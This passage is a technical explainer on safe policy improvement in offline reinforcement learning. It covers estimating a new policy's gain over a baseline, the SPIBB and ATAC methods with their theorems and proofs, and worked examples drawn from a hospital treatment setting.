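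If the estimate behind ρ₋ is too low, a candidate can pass and still be worse than the baseline. With π_ref = μ, the error is small, about 0.043 in the example, and it shrinks as the log grows. With another baseline, it can be much larger. Thomas and colleagues note that importance sampling underestimates a policy that takes actions the behaviour policy never takes. Underestimating the candidate is harmless because its lower bound remains valid, but underestimating the baseline can let a worse candidate pass. In the example where b never appears, importance sampling sets ρ₋ at 0.05 for a baseline that may earn 0.95, so a candidate that earns 0.5 passes easily.

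The safe choice is to set ρ₋ to an upper bound on the baseline's return, here 0.95. This amounts to the separate test described earlier and rejects nearly everything.

ρ₋ can also come from outside the log. A hospital that has followed its own vasopressin protocol for years can average its own patients' outcomes, even if the California records contain nothing like that protocol. The comparison is fair if the two groups of patients are similar. But an accurate ρ₋ only sets the target for the new policy, and the California records must still cover a policy that meets it.

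### Estimating the difference directly

As with the joint test, an analyst can sometimes learn the difference J(π̂) − J(π_ref) well even when both returns are uncertain.

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, developed such estimators for recommender systems. In their setting the baseline usually differs from the behaviour policy by design. The production system makes nearly the same choice every time, which produces data of little use for evaluating alternatives, so companies often collect data with a separate, more random policy. The difference between two importance sampling estimates from such a log is

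(1/N) Σ_i [ (π̂(a_i) − π_ref(a_i)) / μ(a_i) ] · r_i

The variance of this difference is the sum of the two estimates' variances minus twice their covariance. The difference is therefore easier to estimate than π̂'s own return if the baseline estimate's variance is less than twice the covariance. Ouyang and colleagues found that two such estimates were clearly correlated in a simulation where a purely random policy collected the data. They recommend analysing the two policies together or estimating the difference directly.

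In the earlier example, the log contains 90% a and 10% b, and the baseline takes b 90% of the time. If a new policy takes b 80% of the time, separate estimates have margins of error of about 0.11 for the new policy and 0.12 for the baseline. Estimating the difference directly uses weights of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 for a and −0.1/0.1 = −1 for b. The average squared weight is then 0.11, compared with 8.11 for the baseline alone, and the margin of error falls to about 0.014. Most of the error cancels because an overestimate of b's reward raises the estimates for both policies. The gain to be detected is also small, because the policies differ in only 10% of decisions. If the average reward is 0.5 higher for a than for b, the new policy gains 0.05, which the direct estimate would detect but two separate estimates would not.

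Suppose the new policy is a copy of the behaviour policy. The weights in the difference are 0.89 for a and −8 for b, with an average square of 7.11, hardly better than 8.11. The errors do not cancel because the estimates for the two policies rely on different records. This case matters because many offline algorithms keep the new policy close to μ. If the baseline is far from μ, the policies these algorithms produce are hard to compare with it.

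Errors in the estimated reward of an unlogged action also cancel, to the extent that the two policies take that action with the same probability. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) therefore requires μ to cover an action only if the two policies choose it with different probabilities. Suppose b never appears in the data, and the new policy takes it 80% of the time and the baseline 90%. The new policy's return minus the baseline's is then 0.1 × (r(a) − r(b)). If r(a) = 0.5 and r(b) can be anything from 0 to 1, this difference lies between −0.05 and 0.05. That interval is one-ninth as wide as the one for the baseline's return, but it includes zero, so it doesn't show which policy is better.

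The evidence that direct estimates help is good for evaluation but weaker for learning. In simulations with 5 to 15 actions, Jeunen and Ustimenko's estimators detected true differences more often than methods that evaluate each policy separately. Jeunen and Ustimenko also ran two tests with real users of a short-video platform. In the first, a policy trained on a lower bound for its own value raised the target measure by 0.04% to 0.27%. In the second, a policy trained on a lower bound for its gain over the production system raised it by 0.14% to 0.32%. The ranges overlap, and the second test had more than twice as many users, so these results don't establish that training on the gain is better.

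The difference in value between a policy and a baseline can even be easier to analyse than the value of a single policy. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, study experiments that assign apparently inferior treatments less and less often. They estimate how much the best policy in a class would gain over a fixed baseline, such as giving everyone the control treatment. Subtracting the baseline stabilises the variance enough to give valid confidence intervals at rates of decline in assignment probability that earlier results on a single policy's value do not cover.

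With several steps, agreement between the policies is not always enough. In the earlier two-step example, both policies took the same unlogged action last, and its unknown reward cancelled. Suppose instead that they take the same unlogged action first, and that it leads to state X with an unknown probability p and otherwise to state Y. In X the new policy earns 0.2 more than the baseline and in Y it earns 0.2 less. The difference is 0.4p − 0.2, which can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The policies agree on the first action, but where it leads determines how much their later disagreements matter. (The performance difference lemma, which the ATAC method uses, expresses the gap exactly as an average over the states that one of the policies visits.)

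Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) turn this into a formal limit in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. Learning the differences between policies is enough to find the best one in one-step problems with contexts, but not in sequential problems. In their example, two policies share a first action and differ only in states that they reach with a probability of order ε. Any algorithm needs at least (1/ε) · log(1/(2.4δ)) samples, about 212 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 5%, although a calculation based only on the differences suggests that the number stays bounded however small ε is. The limit holds even for learners that choose their own data, so it also applies to learning from a fixed log. Their algorithm learns how one reference policy behaves and then estimates how every other policy deviates from it. In a fixed log, μ is the policy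 whose behaviour is easiest to learn.

A practical way to account for the shared steps is to evaluate both policies with the same model or the same trajectories. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) fits one model to the log, runs both policies in it and puts a confidence interval on the difference. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), which evaluates when to step in during an AI agent's work, subtracts one policy's contribution from the other's on each trajectory before computing the standard error.

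### Too few records or the wrong policy

Coverage can be poor because the log is too short or because the behaviour policy rarely or never takes the baseline's actions. The following table gives approximate margins of error for the one-step example as the log grows.

| Records | Behaviour policy | Baseline, if μ takes b 10% of the time | Baseline, if μ never takes b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.12 | ±0.45 |
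| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.04 | ±0.45 |
| 100,000 | ±0.004 | ±0.012 | ±0.45 |

If μ takes b 10% of the time, evaluating the baseline requires about eight times as many records as evaluating the behaviour policy to the same precision, and more logging under μ will eventually supply them. If μ never takes b, more logging under μ does not help, however many records it adds.

In cases between these, more logging would work in principle but may be impractical. If μ takes b 1% of the time, estimating the baseline's return to within 0.043 requires about 81,000 records, and a hospital might wait decades for that many patients. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports a simulation that made the behaviour policy's rarest actions steadily rarer and changed nothing else. Every method tested got worse, including importance sampling, fitted models and doubly robust estimators.

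The log alone may not show which problem an analyst has. If b is absent from 1,000 records, its probability under μ could be zero or as high as 0.3%, since an action with that probability is absent from about one in twenty logs of that size. The rule that produced the log is more informative. For example, a company that randomises its recommendations can look up the probability of each one. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods are certain to fail when the system always makes the same choice in the same situation, or when an action did not exist at the time the log was written.

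If the logging policy is poorly suited to comparing two other policies, it helps to collect data with a different one. Gupta and Maji work out which policy gives the most precise estimate of the difference between the two. It takes each action in proportion to the difference between the two policies' probabilities of taking it, multiplied by how unpredictable the action's reward is. For example, suppose there are two actions, a and b, with equally unpredictable rewards, and the policies being compared take b 80% and 90% of the time. The best logging policy then takes a and b equally often, and it needs 36% as many records as a policy that takes a 90% of the time to reach the same precision. In Gupta and Maji's simulations, the best version of their method matched the accuracy of an ordinary randomised comparison with 39% to 51% as much data.

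If the baseline's return is unknown, the simplest way to estimate it is to run the baseline. A thousand one-step decisions would give the return to within 0.043, as precisely as about 8,100 records from the behaviour policy that takes b 10% of the time.

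## Copying the baseline where data are scarce: the SPIBB method

An algorithm can improve on a baseline by changing the baseline's choices where the log has plenty of records and copying them everywhere else. Laroche and colleagues call this approach safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling data as in the statistical bootstrap. The user has to supply the baseline's action probabilities, but not its return.

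### The algorithm

SPIBB has four steps:

1. Count the records N(s, a) of every state-action pair in the log.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ records as uncertain. The user chooses the threshold N∧.
3. For each uncertain pair, fix the new policy's probability at the baseline's: π̂(a | s) = π_ref(a | s).
4. Fit a model to the log, using observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and find the policy with the highest return in that model among all policies that obey step 3.

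The last step uses policy iteration, which alternates between computing the action values Q of the current policy in the model and updating the policy in each state. Only the update differs from the standard procedure. Uncertain actions keep their baseline probabilities, and the remaining action with the highest Q gets the rest of the probability.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one such update with four actions in a single state. Actions 1 and 4 are uncertain.

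| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, and an unconstrained algorithm would always choose it. SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.2 because the estimate is based on too few records. It also leaves action 1 at 0.1, although that action looks worst. Actions 2 and 3 have a combined baseline probability of 0.7, and SPIBB assigns all of it to action 3. The estimated value of the state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0.

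The relaxed version can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. Here it moves action 1's probability of 0.1 to action 3, which gives an estimated value of 3.2. Laroche and colleagues could not prove a safety guarantee for this version, but it was safer than the original in most of their experiments.

The constraint also reduces the effect of overestimates on the values of earlier states. An ordinary update would pass back the highest estimate in this state, 4. SPIBB passes back 3.0, an average in which the doubtful estimate of action 4 has a weight of only 0.2.

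### The theorem and the records it demands

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy satisfies J(π̂) ≥ J(π_ref) − ζ, where

ζ = (4 V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − ( Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_ref) )

and Ĵ is the return in the fitted model. The first term is the allowance for model error, which shrinks as the threshold rises. The second is the improvement that the model predicts, which can never be negative because the baseline itself obeys step 3. A high threshold makes the first term small but leaves little of the policy free to change, so the predicted improvement is small too.

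In a grid of 25 states and 4 actions, with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the basic bound given earlier requires about 8.2 million records of every state-action pair for a method that optimises freely. SPIBB's theorem has a constant of 32 instead of 8, so the threshold N∧ must be about 32.8 million if we ignore the predicted improvement. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in their proof is unnecessary, and removing it would bring the threshold back to 8.2 million. SPIBB's advantage is that only the pairs it changes must reach the threshold.

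In practice, Laroche and colleagues used thresholds between 5 and 20. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tuned the threshold for performance on two benchmarks and chose 7 and 10. At N∧ = 20, the error allowance in the example above is 128. In Laroche and colleagues' gridworld, which has the same dimensions as the example, the baseline earns 0.4 and no policy can earn less than 0, so every policy already satisfies the bound. The threshold would have to be about 2 million for the allowance to fall below 0.4. When a state-action pair has 12 records or fewer, the error margin for its transition probabilities alone is wider than the largest possible difference between two distributions.

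The case for small thresholds is therefore experimental. In the gridworld, an agent must cross a 5 × 5 board on which a quarter of its moves go in an unintended direction. Laroche and colleagues generated a log with the baseline, trained a policy on it, and repeated this 100,000 times. They measured the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%. Ordinary optimisation in the fitted model sometimes produced very poor policies even from large logs, because it overestimated the value of actions that appeared only once or twice. SPIBB's worst runs did at least as well as the baseline, except when the threshold was low and the log held only ten trajectories, where they did slightly worse.

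Counting fails when states never repeat exactly. For a simulated helicopter with continuous position and velocity, Laroche and colleagues let each record count partially toward nearby states and combined SPIBB with a neural network. An ordinary deep Q-network trained on the same logs did much worse than the baseline. SPIBB improved the average at every threshold from 1 up, and the worst 10% of runs at thresholds from 8 up. The method depends on a distance measure that suits the task. According to *Deep SPI* (2025), standard safe policy improvement methods do not learn a representation of the states.

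### Where the proof needs the baseline's own data

The new policy still takes uncertain actions with the same probabilities as the baseline, and the model may be badly wrong about where those actions lead. The proof handles this by treating the uncertain actions as part of the environment.

After taking a well-recorded action a in some state, a policy may take several uncertain actions before its next free choice. The proof treats this sequence as one multi-step action, called an option, which consists of taking a and then following the baseline until the next free choice. In a state where the baseline gives its well-recorded actions a total probability of 0.7, the option ends with probability 0.7. Every policy that obeys step 3, including the baseline, is then a way of choosing among the same options. Each option has at least N∧ records, because every record of its first action is also the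 start of a record of the option.

The rest is short. Let ε be the square root in the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated outcome of every option is within a margin ε of the truth. These errors accumulate over time, so the model's return for any policy built from the options is wrong by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Applying this once to π̂ and once to π_ref gives

J(π̂) − J(π_ref) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π_ref) − 4εV_max/(1 − γ)

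which is the theorem.

Who collected the data matters for the margin ε. An option includes the baseline's later choices, so a logged trajectory shows what the option does only if the baseline made those choices. Laroche and colleagues therefore require, in a footnote to the proof, that the trajectories come from the baseline so that the options are consistent with the log.

A two-step example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In state X, the policy can stop and earn 0.4, or continue to state Y. In Y, action c earns 0.5, and action b earns 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The baseline stops 90% of the time in X and takes b 90% of the time in Y. Its expected reward in Y is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, so its expected return from X is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.23 ≈ 0.38.

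Suppose another policy collected the log, stopping 200 times and continuing 200 times, and took b only twice in Y. With N∧ = 10, SPIBB marks b as uncertain and copies the baseline's 90% probability of taking it. If one of the two records of b earned 1, the model values b at 0.5, and therefore Y at 0.5. Continuing now looks better than stopping, and SPIBB can switch because both actions have 200 records. The new policy always continues and earns 0.23, a loss of 0.15. There is a 36% chance that at least one of the two records earns 1 and leads to this mistake. The proof would count 200 samples of the option "continue, then follow the baseline", but only two of those 200 trajectories took the action that the baseline nearly always takes.

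If the baseline had collected the data, 200 visits to Y would contain about 180 records of b. SPIBB would estimate b's reward at about 0.2, switch to c and get 0.5. In the baseline's own log, an action is rare in a frequently visited state only if the baseline rarely takes it, so a bad estimate of it matters little. But an action the baseline usually takes can be rare in a log collected by another policy. A longer log doesn't help if the behaviour policy never takes b.

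The failure can occur only in problems with more than one step. In a one-step problem, SPIBB takes each uncertain action as often as the baseline does, so the action's unknown reward cancels from the difference in their expected rewards, and the method is safe whoever collected the data. For example, if a hospital's log contains only decisions to wait and its protocol is always to start the drug, SPIBB returns the protocol. With several steps, the new policy can reach states with uncertain actions more often than the baseline does, so the unknown rewards no longer cancel.

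Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption limits SPIBB, and they also tested SPIBB on a gridworld log collected by a random policy. SPIBB simplifies the approach of Petrik and colleagues, which minimises robust baseline regret and doesn't need the assumption.

### Estimating an unknown baseline from the log

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which are unknown when the baseline is a group of doctors or human operators. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) estimates them from the action frequencies in the log. If a state appears 50 times and an action was taken in 10 of those cases, the estimated probability of that action is 0.2. Every action gets the same probability in states that never appear in the log. SPIBB then runs as before, using these estimates in place of the baseline's true probabilities.

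The guarantee is still relative to the true baseline, but the slack grows by

(2 R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

where R_max is the largest reward, n the number of trajectories and δ′ an extra failure probability, which counts twice. For the gridworld's dimensions, with R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, about 25 million trajectories would bring this extra slack down to 0.1. Raising N∧ does not reduce it.

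The proof first compares the new policy with the estimated baseline, then the estimated baseline with the true one. For the first comparison, Simão and colleagues argue that the log is more likely under the estimate than under the true baseline, so they can treat the estimate as the behaviour policy and apply SPIBB's theorem. This step seems loose because the log is still a sample from the true baseline, but the estimate converges to the true baseline as the log grows.

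Simão and colleagues tested the method on the helicopter task with 1,000 logs of each size. The table gives the share of runs in which the resulting policy beat the true baseline's average return. The cloned baseline is a neural network trained to predict the logged actions.

| Method | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned baseline, unchanged | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
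| SPIBB with the cloned baseline | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Double DQN, without a baseline | 0.1% | 7.6% |

Not knowing the baseline reduced performance considerably with the smaller logs but only slightly with the larger ones, even though the clone was clearly worse than the policy it imitated.

This method can't help when the baseline did not collect the data, because the frequencies estimate μ rather than π_ref. For the hospital whose log contains only waiting, the estimated baseline would be to wait, and the guarantee would be relative to waiting. The user also can't replace the estimate with π_ref. Simão and colleagues expect other estimates to work as long as each is a policy that could have generated the data, and a protocol that always starts the drug could not have generated a log of waiting. To illustrate, they note that if the extra error term could be removed by tuning, one could take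 an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy.

### Getting more from the same log

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With N∧ = 10, a pair can't change at all until it has its tenth record, and then it can change completely. Soft-SPIBB, by Nadjahi and colleagues, replaces the threshold with an error budget for each state. Moving probability to or from an action uses up the budget in proportion to the uncertainty about that action, which is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of records. An action with four times as many records can therefore move twice as far for the same amount of budget. Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB in their experiments and in those of Simão and colleagues.

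However, its safety proof turned out to be wrong. The proof assumes that the expected uncertainty of the next state-action pair is less than 1/γ times that of the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which a state has only one action, which leads to one of n end states with equal probability. The records of the first state are divided among the n end states, so the average uncertainty is at least √n times as large. At γ = 0.95, two end states are enough to break the assumption. On randomly generated problems with discount factors above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no baseline and log for which the assumption held everywhere.

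Their corrected version also requires the new policy to be at least as good as the baseline in every state, by estimates that value each action at the average return that followed it in the log. Those averages estimate the baseline's action values only if the baseline also made the later decisions, so the corrected proof, like SPIBB's, depends on the baseline having collected the data.

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens SPIBB's bound without changing the algorithm. The bound contains the term 2^|S| because it allows for actions that can lead to any state. For the proof only, the paper rewrites each such transition as a series of yes-or-no steps, in each of which the process either moves to a particular state or goes on to the next step. This replaces the exponential term with one that grows as the square of the number of states. For the 25-state example, the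 required threshold falls from 32.8 million to 18.3 million, and with 1,000 states it would fall from about 903 million to 28 million. Wienhöft and colleagues still call such numbers infeasible, so they use their result to lower a hand-picked threshold without increasing the ζ that it implies. In the gridworld, their tightest version began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as SPIBB needed.

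Engelen and colleagues use knowledge about the environment. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, even if nobody knows what it is. Their method pools the records of all state-action pairs with the same transition probabilities, which lets many more pairs reach the threshold. A second technique removes actions before learning starts. If one action guarantees a return of at least 0.3 whatever the transition probabilities are, and another can never return more than 0.2, the technique removes the second. Each technique reduced the data needed by about two orders of magnitude on some benchmarks and had no effect on others.

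Pooling also has a drawback, because one wrong estimate now affects many pairs. Engelen and colleagues found that the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with plain SPIBB, although raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem in the one environment where they tried it. None of these falls violated the guarantee, but in one environment the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895. The method assumes π_ref = μ, but pooling might also be useful for other baselines, since records of the behaviour policy's moves on one part of the ice would also be informative about a baseline that prefers another part.

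Another weakness of SPIBB is that copying the baseline also copies its dangerous actions. Galesloot and colleagues address this with a method that needs a list of unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible. It computes a range for each transition probability from the log, then removes every action that, in the worst case, is too likely to lead to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its goal. SPIBB runs on the remaining actions, with thresholds of 3 to 7. The gains were largest for small logs. In a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with this filter did better than the average run without it, at every log size tested.

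The filter also applies to the baseline, shifting the probability of each removed action to the permitted ones. SPIBB therefore guarantees that the new policy won't fall below the filtered baseline. If the filter removes a risky action with a high return, the filtered baseline may have a lower return than the original, and the guarantee doesn't cover that difference.

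## Optimising the gap to the behaviour policy: the ATAC method

SPIBB uses counts to determine which actions have enough data in each state, so it needs states that recur. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaces the counts with a learned value function. ATAC chooses the policy π with the highest lower bound on J(π) − J(μ), its gain over the behaviour policy μ. This is relative pessimism with μ as the baseline. The proof that the chosen policy is no worse than μ takes a few lines and needs no coverage condition, but its first step holds only when the baseline is the policy that collected the data.

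### The objective

ATAC searches for a policy π in a class Π. A second component, the critic, is a function f from a class F that serves as an estimate of Q^π. For each policy, the algorithm picks the critic under which that policy compares worst with μ, among functions that fit the log reasonably well. It then selects the policy that does best against its own worst critic. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the policy) moves first and a follower (the critic) responds. In symbols,

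π̂ maximises L(π, f^π) over Π, where f^π minimises L(π, f) + β · B(π, f) over F

L(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

B(π, f) = E_μ[ ( f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a) )² ]

Both averages are over the logged pairs (s, a), and f(s, π) is the average of f(s, ·) over the actions π would take in s. L is the critic's estimate of how much better π's action is than the logged one. B measures how far f is from T^π f, which is the reward plus the discounted value that f assigns to the next state when π acts there. B is zero for the true Q^π, because Q^π equals T^π Q^π.

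The user-chosen weight β sets the critic's penalty for contradicting the data. The earlier log of 1,000 one-step cases has 900 waits and 100 starts of vasopressin. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 for waiting and 0.7 for starting. If a new policy starts the drug with probability q, then L = (q − 0.1) · (f(start) − f(wait)). When q is above 0.1, the critic can reduce L by lowering f(start) and raising f(wait), and β limits how far it shifts these values. Solving the game, with the logged averages taken as exact and f restricted to values between 0 and 1, gives the following results.

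| β | Probability of starting | Guaranteed gain over μ | True gain over μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 28% | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 25 | 55% | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.171 | 0.18 |

The guaranteed gain never exceeds the true gain. A larger β tightens the bound and lets the policy move further from the clinicians' habits. An action that never appears in the log contributes nothing to B, so the critic can assign it a value of 0 whatever β is, and taking it would not raise the policy's objective.

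### The performance difference lemma

The link between L and the real gain is a 2002 result by Kakade and Langford, the performance difference lemma:

J(π) − J(μ) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_μ[ Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) ]

To see why it holds, we can let μ act for the first t steps and π act after that. The return is J(π) when t = 0 and approaches J(μ) as t grows. Increasing t by one replaces π's action in state s_t with μ's action a_t, which lowers the expected return by γ^t times the average of Q^π(s_t, π) − Q^π(s_t, a_t). Summing these losses over all t gives J(π) − J(μ), which equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of that difference over μ's occupancy.

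In each of these comparisons, μ took the earlier steps. The lemma therefore compares actions only at states that μ visits, even though it measures the return of π, which may visit other states. Q^π accounts for what happens in those other states, but the logged data may not be enough to determine Q^π.

Earlier, we used an inequality from Jiang and Xie to explain overestimation. It comes from a more general version of this lemma, with an arbitrary function f in place of Q^π.

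### Why the solution is no worse than the behaviour policy

The proof has two premises. The value class F contains Q^π for every policy π in Π, and Π contains μ. Take any π in Π and any β ≥ 0. Then

(1 − γ)(J(π) − J(μ)) = L(π, Q^π)

= L(π, Q^π) + β · B(π, Q^π)

≥ L(π, f^π) + β · B(π, f^π)

≥ L(π, f^π)

The first line is the lemma. The second adds zero, because Q^π has no Bellman error. The third holds because f^π minimises this sum over F and Q^π is one of the candidates. The last drops a term that cannot be negative. The objective is therefore a lower bound on the gain of every policy in the class. For the policy that ATAC selects,

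(1 − γ)(J(π̂) − J(μ)) ≥ L(π̂, f^π̂) ≥ L(μ, f^μ) = 0

The second inequality holds because π̂ maximises the objective over a set of policies that includes μ. The final equality holds for any critic, because f(s, μ) and f(s, a) have the same average when μ chose the logged actions. So the lower bound is exact at μ, and the maximum can't be below zero.

The guarantee holds even if the critic f^π is far from the true value function Q^π for every policy π, as long as the critic's function class contains Q^π.

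The second premise is easier to violate than it looks. Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots that includes human demonstrations with a robot hand. The demonstrators scored 207.8 at turning a pen, while ATAC scored 53.1. At moving a ball, they scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. None of the other offline methods in the comparison matched the demonstrators on these logs either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that μ was not in Π, because people may act on what happened earlier as well as on the current state. That explanation seems incomplete. In a true Markov decision process, for every policy that uses the history, there is one that uses only the current state and earns the same return. The explanation therefore also requires that the recorded state leaves out something relevant or that the policy class is too narrow. ATAC's implementation does narrow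 the class by requiring every policy to keep some randomness.

### Finite samples

With a real log, the algorithm replaces both averages over μ with averages over N records. This works directly for L, but B needs a correction because each record contains only one next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1 with equal probability. The correct value is 0.5, but predicting it gives a squared error of 0.25 on every record. ATAC subtracts the smallest squared error that any function in F achieves on the same targets, which removes the error caused by this randomness if F is rich enough.

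The theoretical algorithm then runs for K rounds. In each round it computes the worst critic for the current policy and raises the probability of actions that this critic values highly. At the end it returns a mixture, which picks one of the K policies at random before each episode and follows it throughout. With high probability, and up to constant factors on the first two terms,

J(μ) − J(π̂) ≤ (V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(d/N) + β · V_max² · d/((1 − γ)N) + ε_opt

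where d = log(|F||Π|/δ) measures the size of the two classes and ε_opt is the error left by the policy updates. The guarantee now has a slack, and β matters. The second term vanishes as the log grows if β grows more slowly than N. With V_max = 1, d = 10 and 10,000 records, it stays below the first as long as β is under about 32. With a million records the limit is about 316. In the terms introduced earlier, this is robust weak improvement.

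A small β is safe but may gain little. A second theorem by Cheng and colleagues bounds how far ATAC can fall short of any policy that the logged data covers. It requires β to grow as N^(2/3), and the error then shrinks as N^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times the data. Because β still grows more slowly than N, the same setting satisfies both theorems. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no other algorithm with both properties.

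The two theorems differ because of how the critic's errors enter their bounds. When ATAC is compared with some policy π′, the bound contains the average of the critic's error, f − T^π̂ f, over μ's states, minus the same average over the states of π′. These averages cancel if π′ = μ, but for any other π′ they do not, and the logged data must cover π′ to keep the difference small.

ATAC's results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, mostly matched the theory. On one dataset, ATAC beat the behaviour policy for every β tested from 0.01 to 10, while a version with absolute pessimism did so only for a narrow range of β. Both performed worse when β was very large. On another Hopper dataset, which mixes mediocre and expert behaviour, the behaviour policy scored 64.7, ATAC 111.9 and the absolute version 46.5.

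Two facts weaken this evidence. Cheng and colleagues chose β for these scores by running the resulting policies in the simulator, which an offline user can't do. The neural-network code also differs from the algorithm in the proof. Jiang and Xie point out that the code for the absolute version estimates values with conventional incremental updates, which break that method's guarantee, and ATAC's code follows the same template. The curves over β are more informative than the best scores because they show what happens when β hasn't been tuned.

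### Imitation and behaviour regularisation

At β = 0 the critic is not penalised for contradicting the log. Rewards appear only in B, so they no longer affect the result. In the vasopressin example, the critic would assign a value of 0 to starting and 1 to waiting for any policy that starts more often than the clinicians, and the reverse for any policy that starts less often. A policy can avoid scoring below the clinicians only by starting exactly 10% of the time, as they do. More generally, ATAC at β = 0 matches the behaviour policy in every respect that functions in F can distinguish. This makes it a form of imitation learning, related to the adversarial methods that train image generators to match a set of pictures.

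Cheng and colleagues suggest deploying the policy for β = 0 first, then raising β step by step and stopping when the return drops. Each of these policies should perform about as well as μ or better, so the tuning carries little risk.

Behaviour-regularised methods, which penalise departures from the logged actions, get their safety from the same end of the scale. TD3+BC, a simple and widely used example, chooses a single action π(s) in each state to maximise

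α · Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

averaged over the log, with Q rescaled and the squared distance divided by the number of action dimensions. At α = 0 only the penalty remains and the method copies the log.

Even a copy of the behaviour policy μ can perform worse than μ. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that the TD3+BC penalty is equivalent to a penalty on the distance from the mean logged action in each state. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean action is to drive straight into it. This is another case where Π does not contain μ, because Π here contains only deterministic policies.

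The larger problem is that scores fall as α grows. Choi and colleagues ran TD3+BC on nine D4RL locomotion tasks over a wide range of weights. The average score was 66.6 for α up to 3, 41.9 for α between 3 and 20, and 19.3 for α between 20 and 80. A strong penalty prevents useful changes, and a weak one lets the policy exploit errors in Q. They did better by training a chain of four policies, with a quarter of the weight at each stage. The first policy is still anchored to the log, and each later one is anchored to the policy before it. The chain raised the average to 79.9 in the middle range, but its average fell to 41.4 in the highest.

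ATAC is closer to these methods than its description suggests. In the one-step example, the critic's response is equivalent to a penalty of (π(a) − μ(a))²/(2β μ(a)), summed over the actions, as long as no value reaches its limit of 0 or 1. This is a form of behaviour regularisation, with a larger penalty for raising the probability of rarely logged actions. The methods differ when F carries information about the actions' values. If every function in F gives two similar doses nearly the same value, ATAC can switch between them with almost no penalty, whereas a penalty on actions penalises the switch regardless of its effect on the return.

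### Putting another baseline in the formula

For a baseline other than μ, the lemma becomes

J(π) − J(π_ref) = (1/(1 − γ)) · E_π_ref[ Q^π(s, π) − Q^π(s, a) ]

The average now runs over states that π_ref visits and actions that π_ref takes. The log holds neither. The user can supply the actions by querying the baseline. It is tempting to keep the logged states and change only the action term:

L′(π, f) = E_μ[ f(s, π) − f(s, π_ref) ]

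This is not an estimate of the gain over π_ref, even with unlimited data and a perfect critic. Suppose a task has two steps and no discounting. In the first, waiting leads to state Y and starting a drug leads to state Z, both without reward. The behaviour policy always waits, so the log contains Y but never Z. The baseline and the new policy both start the drug. They would act differently in the second step:

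| Second state | In the log? | Reached by the baseline? | New policy's reward | Baseline's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Yes | No | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Z | No | Yes | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |

The two policies agree in the first step, so the difference there is zero. L′ with the true Q^π, summed over the logged states, is therefore +0.1. The real difference in return is −0.7, because both policies go to Z. The formula counts an improvement in a state that neither policy reaches and leaves out the loss in Z.

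An algorithm that maximised L′ could well choose this policy. In the first step it would copy the baseline, because the critic can assign any value to starting, an action that is not in the log, and departing from the baseline there would look harmful. In Y it would pick the action that the log shows to be better. In Z it could do anything, since the objective doesn't depend on what the policy does there. Only the first line of the proof fails. The later lines still show that the maximum of the objective is at least zero, but the objective no longer bounds J(π) − J(π_ref).

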